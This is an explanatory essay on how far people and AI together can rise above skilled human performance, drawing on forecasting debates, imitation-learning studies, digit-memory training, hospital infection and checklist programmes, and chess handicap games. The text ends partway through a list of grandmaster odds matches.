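# How Far Above Typical Human Performance People and AI Together Can Reach

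## The claim that skilled people are already near the limit

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now perform many tasks as well as trained people, and researchers disagree about how much further performance can rise when people and AI work together. Some writers hold that skilled people, especially in teams and with simple software, already come close to the best that is possible in most real-world work, so AI can add little to the best results. Others reply that nobody has shown where the limit lies, and that earlier methods and tools repeatedly raised performance past supposed limits. The answer affects how much benefit to expect from AI in fields such as medicine and forecasting. It also affects safety, because a well-equipped team of people can more easily control a machine that cannot forecast or persuade better than they can.

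### Three levels of performance

Suppose a dispatcher at a taxi firm tells callers how long a ride to the airport will take, and an estimate counts as correct if it falls within five minutes of the actual time. Typical skilled performance is what a trained dispatcher ordinarily achieves with the usual methods and tools, say 80 correct estimates in 100. Best observed performance is the highest level anyone has reached, perhaps 90, by a dispatcher who used to drive the routes herself. The ceiling is the best that any person, machine or combination of them could achieve with the information available when the caller rings. Nobody at the firm knows the ceiling, which could be 92 or 98. If the record of 90 stands for ten years, performance has reached a plateau, which may mean that the dispatchers have reached the ceiling or only that nobody has tried a new method.

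The ceiling lies below 100 because some delays are unforeseeable. If a lorry sheds its load ten minutes after the call, no dispatcher could have allowed for it. Irreducible error is the error that remains however good the judge is, because the outcome is partly random or depends on information nobody can have. This error can change over time. If the city begins to publish readings from road sensors, dispatchers can foresee some delays that they couldn't before, and the ceiling rises even though they are no more skilful.

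In a few fields, theory or exhaustive calculation can establish the best possible performance. In others, people can only compare performers with one another. In the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that a perfect forecasting record means nothing if all the questions were as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so a forecaster's skill can be judged only against that of others on the same questions. Such comparisons show the best performance observed so far, but not how much better anyone could do.

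### Why the size of a gain depends on the unit

Suppose the taxi firm trains all its dispatchers up to the record, from 80 correct estimates in 100 to 90. The size of this improvement depends on how you measure it. Correct estimates rise by an eighth, and misses fall by half, from 20 to 10. If 8 rides in every 100 have a delay nobody could foresee, only 12 of the original misses were avoidable, and the training has removed 10 of those, or five sixths.

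The answer changes again if the measure is speed or money. Software that matched the old 80 correct estimates but took a second instead of a minute would not improve accuracy, but it would let one dispatcher serve many more callers. The money saved would depend on which misses the software prevented, since one missed long-haul flight costs more than many late dinners. The claim that AI can add little at the top may therefore be true when measured by the share of tasks solved but false when measured by the errors that remain, so anyone who makes it should name the unit.

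Goel, Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, with simple statistical models, and found that the markets did better by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that these percentages refer to root mean squared error, a measure of how far forecasts typically miss, so a reader who takes them for the share of winners picked will misjudge how much the markets added.

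### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The claim that people are near the limit owes much of its current form to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They argue that the ability to change one's environment, which they call power, is what matters for society. Modern people have far more of it than their distant ancestors because they have better knowledge and technology, though their bodies and brains differ little. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who also have access to AI, a choice that is open to dispute, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

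They then say that the main handicap people still have is speed, which explains why a chess player working with a strong program can hardly do better than defer to it. But they argue that most work requires neither long chains of rapid calculation nor split-second reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole.

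From this they infer that AI will far outperform people in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many others, they think, irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the limit it sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

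The claim can hold even if AI keeps improving. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and they expect people who use AI to improve along with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge some human limitations, which they call minor, but admit that they do not know how much allowance to make for them. Forecasters are often poorly calibrated, meaning that the events they call 70% likely do not happen 70% of the time, and persuaders run out of patience. What counts as evidence against their prediction depends on the size of that allowance. If a machine beat a team of forecasters purely because its probabilities were better calibrated, one reader would score the prediction as wrong, while another would correct for a known human flaw and score it as right. Patience is even harder to discount, since a persuader who never tires can keep talking.

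The historical record shows that tools have increased human ability. The chess example is also sound, but it is one game, and Narayanan and Kapoor only assert that speed seldom matters elsewhere. Their conclusion depends most on the idea that irreducible error is high and people are near it, which they predict without estimating either quantity. Early results are disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the leading systems level with the most accurate human forecasters but not clearly ahead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the questions behind that finding. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be.

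### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, answers this claim most directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group agrees that some fields contain error that no one can remove, but sees "no reason to place this at the human level".

The group argues that there is no single human level of skill. The most able person in a village of 100 will lose to the most able in a city of a million, who will lose to the most able in the world. If skill followed a bell curve, the best of 100 people would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. The group thinks talent has a longer tail than this, which would widen the gaps. But these figures describe ability, and results may not improve as much. Two dispatchers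 of very different talent will score almost the same once both have eliminated nearly all avoidable misses.

The group also argues from history that people hailed as the limit of human potential are later surpassed, and that tools raise the record too. In forecasting, the political scientist Philip Tetlock began formally scoring predictions around 1985 and identified a small number of superforecasters, whose forecasts were more accurate than the previous best. Around 2015, the forecasting site Metaculus developed ways of weighting and combining many forecasts, and software such as Squiggle made probabilistic modelling widely available. The group suggests that a writer in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the upper limit, a writer in 2010 individual superforecasters, and a writer in 2020 teams of superforecasters without software.

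This is the group's best evidence. Pundits and superforecasters both worked largely from public information, so the superforecasters' lead shows that pundits were making avoidable errors. We can only guess what someone would have written in 1980, however, and past room for improvement doesn't show how much room remains. If a taxi firm's record rises from 80 to 90, the firm learns that 80 was not the ceiling, but it still can't tell whether the ceiling is 92 or 98.

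Other parts of the reply are analogies. The group compares a baseball player on steroids with an earlier star who had none, and likens a limit at the current human record to the belief that the fastest sprinter's 25 miles an hour must be the speed of light. These comparisons show that a record and a limit are different things, but not how far apart they are in forecasting or persuasion. A reader who commented beneath the post used the athletic comparison against the group, arguing that runners keep getting faster, but by smaller and smaller margins, and that Narayanan and Kapoor need not deny that kind of progress. Arithmetic supports the reader's point. If the record for the mile fell by four seconds in one generation, two in the next and one in the one after, halving each time, it would keep falling forever but never by more than eight seconds in total.

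The last argument is that evolution did not select for the best possible Brier score (the squared difference between a stated probability and what happened, averaged over many questions), so human brains would be at the limit for this task only by luck. This removes one possible reason to expect the limit to be at the human level, but it doesn't show where the limit is. The group concedes this. It thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that the room for improvement in forecasting may be small, and it adds in a footnote that the limit could be exactly where people are now.

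Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that their claim is about computation. A huge amount of calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage in chess, but they regard the computational structure of forecasting as fairly simple, so they think a trained team with modest tools can extract almost everything the data contain. They do not hold the biological view that the argument from evolution is meant to refute. They also do not regard irreducible error as fixed, because better polling makes better election forecasts possible, and so does better training, some of which may come from research done with AI.

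The height of the ceiling, which rises as information improves, is different from the distance between the best people and the ceiling at a given date. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept any number of records broken because of better data, but records broken with the same information are a problem for them, because those reveal a distance that earlier champions had not noticed. It is still disputed whether more computation, applied to the same information, beats a trained team with simple tools. Experiments are needed to settle this, and general arguments about human nature help little.

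### Whether a system that imitates people can exceed them

A separate argument for a human limit is based on how language models learn, which is by predicting text that people wrote. A perfect predictor would reproduce people's mistakes along with their knowledge, so according to this argument it could equal its sources but never surpass them.

This claim is wrong because a group's combined answer can be more accurate than any member's. If three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such judges, the figure is 83.7%. A machine that has learned how all the judges answer, and gives the most common answer, gains the same advantage without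 any insight of its own.

The gain depends on the judges making independent mistakes. If the three judges always err together, their majority vote is right 70% of the time, the same as each judge alone. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, independent voting lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) used a formal model to derive five ways an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. One is averaging over many people, which removes noise, as with the judges. Another is specialisation. People mostly write about what they know, so a model that predicts the usual answer to a question about insects will sound like an entomologist.

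A model can also combine what different people know. In Cunningham's example, the world contains three hidden quantities, say 10, 3 and 2. One person has seen that they add up to 15, and that the total is 9 when the second is subtracted instead of added, so she can work out that the second is 3. Another person has also seen the total of 15, and has seen 11 when the third is subtracted, so he can work out that the third is 2. Neither person knows enough to calculate the result when the second and third are both subtracted from the first. A model that learns from both people's records can calculate it as 15 − 6 − 4 = 5.

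The remaining mechanisms are better prior assumptions and tacit knowledge. A model with better prior assumptions might detect a cycle in astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham knew of no clear case in language models, but he cites studies going back to the 1950s in which simple regression formulas beat experts at clinical judgments from a handful of cues. Those experts were below the ceiling, although Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a regression formula is the kind of simple tool they have in mind. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot state. People often recognise a good summary more easily than they write one, and a system that learns from their ratings can exploit the difference. In one study that Cunningham discusses, raters preferred such a system's summaries to human ones 70% of the time, though he doubts that the human writers were aiming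 at the same goal as the raters.

Cunningham also distinguished four grades of "superhuman":

- the machine's error is no larger than the average error of individual people;
- it is no larger than the error of the answer obtained by averaging everyone's answers;
- it is no larger than the error of the best single person;
- it is no larger than the error of whichever person happens to be best on each separate question.

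He thought that imitation could easily achieve all but the last, by reducing noise and combining expertise. The last is the hardest and bears most on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about teams, since it describes a team that always knows which of its members to trust. Imitation can also do worse than people when they leave much of what they know unrecorded, or when those who write most about a subject know least about it, as may happen with conspiracy theories. In 2023 Cunningham found little clear evidence for or against superhuman results, partly because many tests used human answers as the answer key, which made it impossible to see a machine surpass the people who wrote the key.

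A year later, *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment with small language models trained on the written moves of games from the chess site Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The researchers gave the models no rules and no picture of the board. They then had each model play 300 games against a standard chess program and calculated its rating.

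The key setting was the "temperature", which controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable move. At a temperature of 1, the model draws moves in the same proportions as the players did. Zhang and colleagues proved that, when every player is equally represented, such a model cannot beat the best of those players, because its expected score is their average. At a temperature near zero, it plays the most common move almost every time, which amounts to a majority vote. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 then played at about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a few critical positions where many weak players blunder, but each in a different way.

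The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the stronger players. To explain the result, they suggested that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 with random errors added, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 in the same way. Players at that level share their remaining errors, so voting does not remove them. The researchers warned that their result was not evidence of solutions beyond a human expert's reach. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* likewise treats the model as a way to extract what a crowd of middling players knows, comparable to averaging fairgoers' guesses at the weight of an ox.

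A later paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), went beyond voting. The researchers trained models on text that simulated experts wrote about invented facts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This is consistent with the result for judges who were right 40% of the time, because the experts' wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives, which left the right answer the most common. When experts shared misconceptions, voting was no longer reliable, but a model could still do well if each expert wrote more about the subjects they knew. The researchers also asked questions that no expert could answer, because each required two facts held by different experts. A model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Its score rose to more than 60% when it wrote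 out the intermediate step.

So imitation does not limit a system to the level of the best individual. But pooling cannot explain the discovery of something that none of the sources knew and that does not follow from combining their knowledge. Abreu and colleagues call this skill discovery and leave it outside their framework. Pooling also cannot explain AlphaZero, which learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, starting with little more than a description of the game. Cunningham does not class self-play as imitation, because the program trains on whether it won. Where every human source is wrong in the same way, a system needs a check that is independent of what people have already written, such as the result of a game or a measurement.

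## Large gains from better methods in memory and hospital care

In both digit memory and hospital infection prevention, the same people achieved much better results by changing only their methods. Digits recalled and infections per patient are easy to count, so the gap between ordinary performance and what is possible is easier to see in these fields than in forecasting or persuasion.

### The span of seven digits

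In a digit-span test, an experimenter reads out random digits, usually one a second, and the listener repeats them in order. Most people manage about seven. Miller (1956) made that number famous in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, arguing that the span of immediate memory severely limits how much information a person can take in and remember.

Miller's claim was more careful than the number's later reputation suggests. He suspected that the many sevens in psychology and folklore were a coincidence. He also wrote that people can break the limit, or at least stretch it, by recoding what they hear into larger "chunks", as when a listener hears 1, 9, 4, 5 and remembers a single year. But Miller did not establish how far an ordinary person could stretch the limit.

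### How one student reached 79 digits

In the late 1970s, the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson recruited an undergraduate, Steve Faloon, to practice memorizing digits. Ericsson recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that an older study had reported students improving at this but had given no details of how they did it. He describes Faloon as about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that after more than 230 hours of practice, Faloon's digit span had risen from 7 to 79.

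*A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979), an interim report from when Faloon had reached 70 digits, explains the method. The next sequence was one digit longer if he recalled the current one correctly and one digit shorter if he didn't. After a random half of the trials, he described what he had been thinking.

At first Faloon repeated the digits to himself, as most people do. On the fifth day he began to turn them into running times. He was a good long-distance runner, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He built up 11 main categories of race, from the half mile to the marathon. When the digits didn't make a plausible time, he used ages and dates. He remembered 893 as a very old man aged 89.3, and 1946 as the year after the Second World War ended. Running times made up 62% of his codes and ages another 25%. Each code linked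 three or four meaningless digits to something he already knew, so he could remember them as a single item.

Coding alone cannot explain 79 digits. A person who can hold seven items and packs four digits into each reaches 28 at most. Faloon stalled earlier, at about 18 digits, because he could not keep more than three or four groups in order. He got past this by arranging the groups into larger groups: first two groups of four digits, then two groups of three, then a few last digits that he repeated to himself. His span rose quickly until he had more than four groups at each length, and then he stalled again. He tried using the middle one of five groups as a peg for the others, but this failed. He then added another level by dividing the larger groups into subgroups, and his span began to rise again.

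Chase and Ericsson had evidence for this arrangement beyond his own description. When he recited a sequence, he spoke the digits within a group quickly and paused for about two seconds between groups, and his voice fell at the end of each larger set. In another test, they gave him one group and asked which had come just before or after it. He took 4.4 seconds on average when both groups belonged to the same set and 10.0 seconds when they belonged to different sets.

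They also trained two other people. They taught Faloon's system directly to one, a runner, and after about 75 hours he was ahead of where Faloon had been at the same stage. The other worked independently for about 100 hours and invented her own codes from dates and times of day, so that 9365342 became 3:42 in the afternoon on 3 September 1965. Her codes were at least as ingenious as Faloon's, but she never planned in advance how to group the digits. She levelled off at about 18 digits, where Faloon had first plateaued, then lost motivation and left. At that point both lacked a way to organise more than four groups, but someone who saw only their graphs would have had good reason to think that 18 digits was the limit.

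The experiment involved very few people, and the two who recalled the most digits were both runners who could use the same codes. But one ordinary person's success is enough to show that such a feat is possible for an ordinary person. *Neural Evidence of Superior Memory*, a later review, reports that two students with normal initial spans eventually recalled more than 80 digits.

### Fixed capacity and performance on a task

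After Faloon had practiced for three months, the experimenters switched him from digits to letters, and his span fell back to about six consonants, roughly the same as anyone else's. He had been coding digits as running times, and he had no familiar letter strings he could use in the same way.

Capacity is how much a person's mind or body can handle at once, such as the number of separate items someone can hold in short-term memory. Performance is the result a person achieves on a task, such as the number of digits recalled. The two are easy to confuse when everyone uses the same method, because performance then rises and falls with capacity. Chase and Ericsson concluded that Faloon's capacity had not changed. He never made a code longer than five digits, and whenever six digits were left at the end, he split them into threes. After some early trouble with five groups, he never put more than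 four groups in a set. They estimated the reliable capacity of short-term memory at three or four units, both before and after training.

A capacity this small can support a very long span. Suppose someone can keep only four things in order, but each can stand for four others. Four digits make a group, four groups make a set of 16 digits, and four sets make 64. One more level would give 256. Faloon's own arrangement was less regular. The limit of four applies at every level, but it does not limit the number of levels. Something else eventually limits the span, perhaps the time it takes to find a code when a new digit arrives every second. Faloon kept improving beyond 50 digits although he had stopped making substantial changes to his system, and Chase and Ericsson thought this was partly because he had become faster at using it.

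Psychologists disagree about whether the small fixed store exists. *Memory behavior requires knowledge structures, not memory stores* argues that the experiment should have been taken to refute models that include one, and that Chase and Ericsson saved these models by adding a separate mechanism. Chase and Ericsson's later theory held that working memory, the material a person can use at a given moment, does grow with skill, because the expert can fetch knowledge directly from long-term memory. Both sides accept that performance rose more than tenfold, but they disagree about whether the span of seven digits had measured a fixed store or was merely the usual result of repeating digits to oneself.

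How well someone does on one memory task can be a poor guide to how well they will do on a similar one. Chao Lu, who memorised decimals of pi, spent thousands of hours learning digits at his own pace. When researchers tested him for *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits* (2009), his digit span was in the normal range, whereas most memorists have spans above 15 digits.

The experiment shows that anyone who infers a limit on a task from a limit of the brain must also show that no method gets around it. Even this narrow result counts against the view that human biology puts the ceiling close to current performance. It also weakens the AI Futures Project's argument that evolution did not design brains to make accurate forecasts, since people with a good method may do well at tasks that their brains are badly suited to.

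However, we should not expect a tenfold gain in every task. The score of seven came from untrained listeners, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's claim concerns trained people with tools. Higher scores were also already on record. In a longer report, Chase and Ericsson noted that experts in mental arithmetic generally had spans two or three times the normal one, and cited studies going back to 1907. A digit-span test also gives listeners all the information they need, and a tape recorder would get every digit right. Forecasters face irreducible error, which they cannot remove by organising what they know differently.

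### Central-line infections in Michigan

Hospital care is closer to ordinary skilled work. Doctors insert a tube called a central line into a large vein to treat and monitor patients, but bacteria can enter the blood along it. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) cited estimates that central lines caused up to 80,000 such infections and 28,000 deaths a year among intensive-care patients in the United States. They wrote that nobody knew how many of the infections were preventable.

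They tried to find out in Michigan, where 108 intensive-care units agreed to take part and 103 supplied data. The programme concentrated on five practices:

- washing hands;
- using full-barrier precautions, such as sterile drapes and gowns, when inserting the line;
- cleaning the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine;
- avoiding the vein in the groin where possible;
- removing lines that the patient no longer needed.

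The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, already recommended all five practices. The programme got staff to follow them more reliably. Each unit appointed at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work. Staff kept the supplies together on a cart, so that nobody had to hunt for them, and went through a checklist. If a doctor skipped a step, colleagues stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency. On daily rounds the team discussed which lines could come out, and it regularly received its own infection figures. At the start, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in the kits for inserting lines, so the researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it.

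Pronovost and colleagues counted infections per 1,000 catheter-days. A catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day. Before the programme, the median unit had a rate of 2.7. Within three months of the units adopting the practices, the median fell to zero and stayed there through 18 months of follow-up. The mean fell from 7.7 to 2.3 in the first three months and to 1.4 by the end of follow-up, a total drop of 82%. The estimated reduction was smaller, at 66%, in a statistical model that allowed for differences among hospitals.

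A median of zero means that at least half the units recorded no infections in a three-month period, not that the infections disappeared. Many of the units were small, and a typical one had about 500 catheter-days in three months. If its underlying rate was 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, it would average 0.7 infections in that time. If infections occurred independently, it would then record none about half the time (e^−0.7 ≈ 0.5), despite the continuing risk. Later accounts have tended to lose this distinction. AHRQ PSNet's *Matching Michigan*, a summary on a US government patient safety site, describes the study as having nearly eliminated the infections, and *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*, a study of Spanish hospitals, reports that the rate fell to zero. The mean of 1.4 is a better guide to how many patients still became infected.

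The study compared units before and after the programme, without a control group. Randomisation was not feasible because every team wanted the programme and wanted to decide when to begin. Only 55 of the 103 units supplied baseline figures, mostly because 40 of the others started the programme immediately. The researchers lacked the money to watch lines being inserted, so they could not tell how often staff followed the five practices. The units were introducing other safety measures at the same time. However, infection-control staff independent of the units collected the figures, and the estimated reduction was even larger, at 85%, in the 53 units with continuous data from the baseline onwards. It is hard to doubt that infections fell sharply, but less certain how much of the fall the programme caused.

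### How much of the fall the programme caused

England tried to repeat the result in more than 200 intensive-care units between 2009 and 2011, in a programme called Matching Michigan. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports a 60% reduction in adult units. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) gives a final rate of 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as Michigan's 1.4. The two English figures imply a starting rate of about 3.7, less than half of Michigan's.

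The English units joined the programme in four groups at different dates, so units already in it could be compared with those still waiting. Infections were falling just as fast in the waiting units, and so were infections that patients had acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target. Much of the improvement evidently came from a trend that was already under way. A simple before-and-after comparison would not have shown this, and its results would have seemed to confirm the Michigan study.

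Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed staff. Only one of the 17 transformed its practice in response to the programme. Five strengthened efforts they had already begun, and 11 changed little. The health department had been promoting almost the same practices since 2007, so little in the programme was new to staff, and some resented it as another order from above. In Michigan, the checklist had been new to the units, and regular meetings and calls had kept the teams in contact.

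The English result therefore weakens the case for the programme much more than the case for the practices. Rates in the waiting units probably fell because hospitals were already adopting better infection control by other routes. Whether or not the programme caused the fall, infection rates in England dropped by more than half without any great advance in medical technology, so the earlier rates had been well above what was achievable.

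There is better evidence that the programme can also speed up improvement. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a later trial outside Michigan that randomly assigned hospitals and found that those using the programme improved faster than the general trend. They also cite a comparison of 95 Michigan hospitals with 364 others in the region. Deaths in hospital fell more in Michigan, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more.

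In Spain, central-line infections fell markedly in intensive care after a national programme began in 2009. In the same hospitals, infections from other kinds of catheter rose on ordinary wards. This suggests that improvement depends on where staff direct their effort and does not spread to other areas by itself. Central-line infections rose again during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the improvement is not permanent either.

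Some of the differences between hospitals may also come from how they count infections. A unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections, however well it cares for its patients. Units in England varied considerably in how they detected and reported infections, which was one reason for setting up a standard national surveillance system after 2011.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

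The record of surgical checklists is more discouraging. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item list that the surgical team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The list includes checks such as whether the team has the right patient, has given antibiotics within the past hour and has accounted for every sponge. The study followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after, in eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication from 11.0% to 7.0%.

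The World Health Organization estimated that worldwide use of the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Ontario soon provided a much larger test when it began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after it in 101 hospitals, which together performed more than 100,000 operations in each period. After adjustment for differences among patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

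The checklist may still have reduced deaths. The confidence interval for the odds of dying ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is compatible with a modest benefit but not with one as large as in the eight hospitals. For complications, the interval ran from a 10% reduction to a 3% increase, far from the 36% fall that Haynes and colleagues had found.

One possible explanation is that Ontario's hospitals recorded the checklist as complete without carrying it out properly. In 2013, after the study periods, almost all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures in an editorial reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The eight pilot hospitals had each appointed a local leader and measured their own failings before they began. Most of Ontario's hospitals ran some kind of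 training too, but Urbach and colleagues acknowledged that the only other studies to match the original effect had included team training or a more comprehensive safety system. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), their later summary, is subtitled "Overpromised or Underdelivered?", which leaves open whether the checklist's benefits were overstated or the hospitals used it poorly.

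Another explanation is that Ontario had less to gain. About 61% of its patients went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the eight pilot hospitals. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the pilot hospitals' rate afterwards. Even in the pilot, the fall in the death rate at the four hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant.

### Why uneven practice leaves the most to gain

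Even skilled and careful staff can fall short because a procedure has many steps. If a doctor performs each of five steps 90% of the time, and lapses are independent, she completes all five only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. If a checklist raises each step to 99%, she completes all five 95% of the time. Similarly, before the eight surgical hospitals introduced the checklist, staff used a pulse oximeter, which monitors oxygen in the blood, for 94% of patients and counted the sponges for 85%, but they carried out all six of the safety measures that the researchers tracked for only 34%. With the checklist, this rose to 57%.

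The benefit depends on how often staff were skipping steps. Suppose that lines inserted correctly lead to 1 infection per 1,000 catheter-days, and lines with a skipped step lead to 9. A unit that completes every step for 20% of its lines has a rate of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.4. A unit that does so for 95% has a rate of 1.4. If both units begin completing every step for every line, the first prevents 6.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days and the second only 0.4, although the method works equally well in both.

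Haynes and colleagues' results for individual hospitals fit this account in part. At one hospital in a low- or middle-income country, staff gave antibiotics correctly to 30% of patients before the checklist and 96% with it, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. That hospital had about 9% of the study's patients but accounted for more than a third of the total reduction in complications, when each hospital's change is weighted by its number of patients. Still, the overall reduction remained significant when the researchers removed any single hospital.

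At another hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though staff already carried out all six measures for 94% of patients and the checklist did not change that figure. The introductions and briefings that came with the checklist may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how often teams held them. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied, or part of the fall may have been chance.

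The spread of infection rates in Michigan also suggests uneven practice. Three quarters of the units began at or below 4.8 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, but the mean was 7.7, so a minority must have had very high rates. Some of that spread was chance, because a unit with 75 catheter-days in three months has a rate of 13 after a single infection, even if its staff did nothing wrong.

A better method can therefore raise typical skilled performance a long way without raising the best observed performance. If the best units already follow every step, the average improves because the others catch up. Faloon's method, by contrast, took him far beyond ordinary listeners and even beyond experts in mental arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about the best performance, so the hospital results do not contradict it. If anything, they support the idea that people with simple tools can do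 very well, since the tools here were a cart and a sheet of paper. But they also show that highly trained people may work far below that level for years, and that a new tool can look much more powerful when compared with the average practitioner than with the best.

Infection rates have a known limit, because they cannot go below zero. Once the mean is 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, any further method, with or without AI, can prevent at most another 1.4, less than a fifth of Michigan's starting rate.

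## How far the best chess and Go players were from perfect play

Chess and Go also have a limit on how well anyone can play, because every position has a best possible result for each side. Both games are far too large for anyone to calculate that result from the starting position, and in chess, researchers have calculated it exhaustively only for positions with up to seven pieces. For other positions, they can compare the best people with machines that play better, which shows the minimum by which people fell short of perfect play.

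### How ratings and handicaps measure a gap

Elo ratings predict what share of the points one player will score against another, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. If a player is rated D points above an opponent, the expected share is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%, and a player rated 400 points above has 91%. Grandmasters, who hold the highest chess title, are usually rated around 2500 or more, and the best players in the world are near 2800.

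The formula can also convert a result into a rating. In November 2025, players at a chess club in Jerusalem played 31 slow games against a version of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a free chess program, or engine. Leela started each game without one of its rooks. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points out of 31. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, and 400 × log₁₀(22/9) is 155, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321, the figure given in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The estimate is rough because there were so few games. If the results were independent, any rating from about 2220 to 2460 would be compatible with them.

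Ratings measure how well players do against each other, not how close they come to perfect play. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that if the best people played 99% as well as possible and machines 99.9%, the machines might still win every game. Handicaps give a more concrete measure. In chess, the stronger side starts with pieces missing, which players call giving odds, and in Go, the weaker side starts with extra stones on the board. The handicap at which both sides score equally measures the gap between them in pieces or stones.

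Chess players usually state this gap in pawns. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at the start of a game a missing knight is worth about 3 pawns, a rook about 4 and a queen about 8. The textbook value of 5 for a rook suits the endgame, when the board is emptier.

### Early predictions about chess machines

Experts misjudged chess computers in both directions. In the late 1950s, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years. In 1968 David Levy, an international master (the title below grandmaster), bet a group of AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers simultaneously in 1985 and beat them all.

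In 1996 Levy predicted that Kasparov, the world champion, would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0, and said he would stake his life on it. Kasparov won 4–2. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) recounts that he lost the 1997 rematch to a machine that could examine 200 million moves a second. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) reports that the machine's positional play in one game was so patient that Kasparov accused IBM of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly 20 years.

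Levy's first prediction was about how fast engineers would make progress, and he judged that well. His success gave him no evidence about whether progress would stop near the level of the best people. Simon's mistake shows that room for improvement doesn't guarantee fast progress, since much better play than the human champion's was possible and machines still took four decades to reach the champion's level.

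### The handicap that engines can give

Alexander writes that a one-pawn handicap would have been enough to put people back ahead of Deep Blue, and that engines can now give people a handicap of 2.4 pawns. He rounds this up to three and treats it as the minimum gap between the best human play and perfect play. He doesn't say how much time the players have, which heavily affects how large a handicap an engine can give.

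Since 2024, developers have trained versions of Leela especially for games in which it starts with pieces missing. Several grandmasters have played them:

- Aleksandr Lenderman played 18 games at knight odds, reported in Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024).
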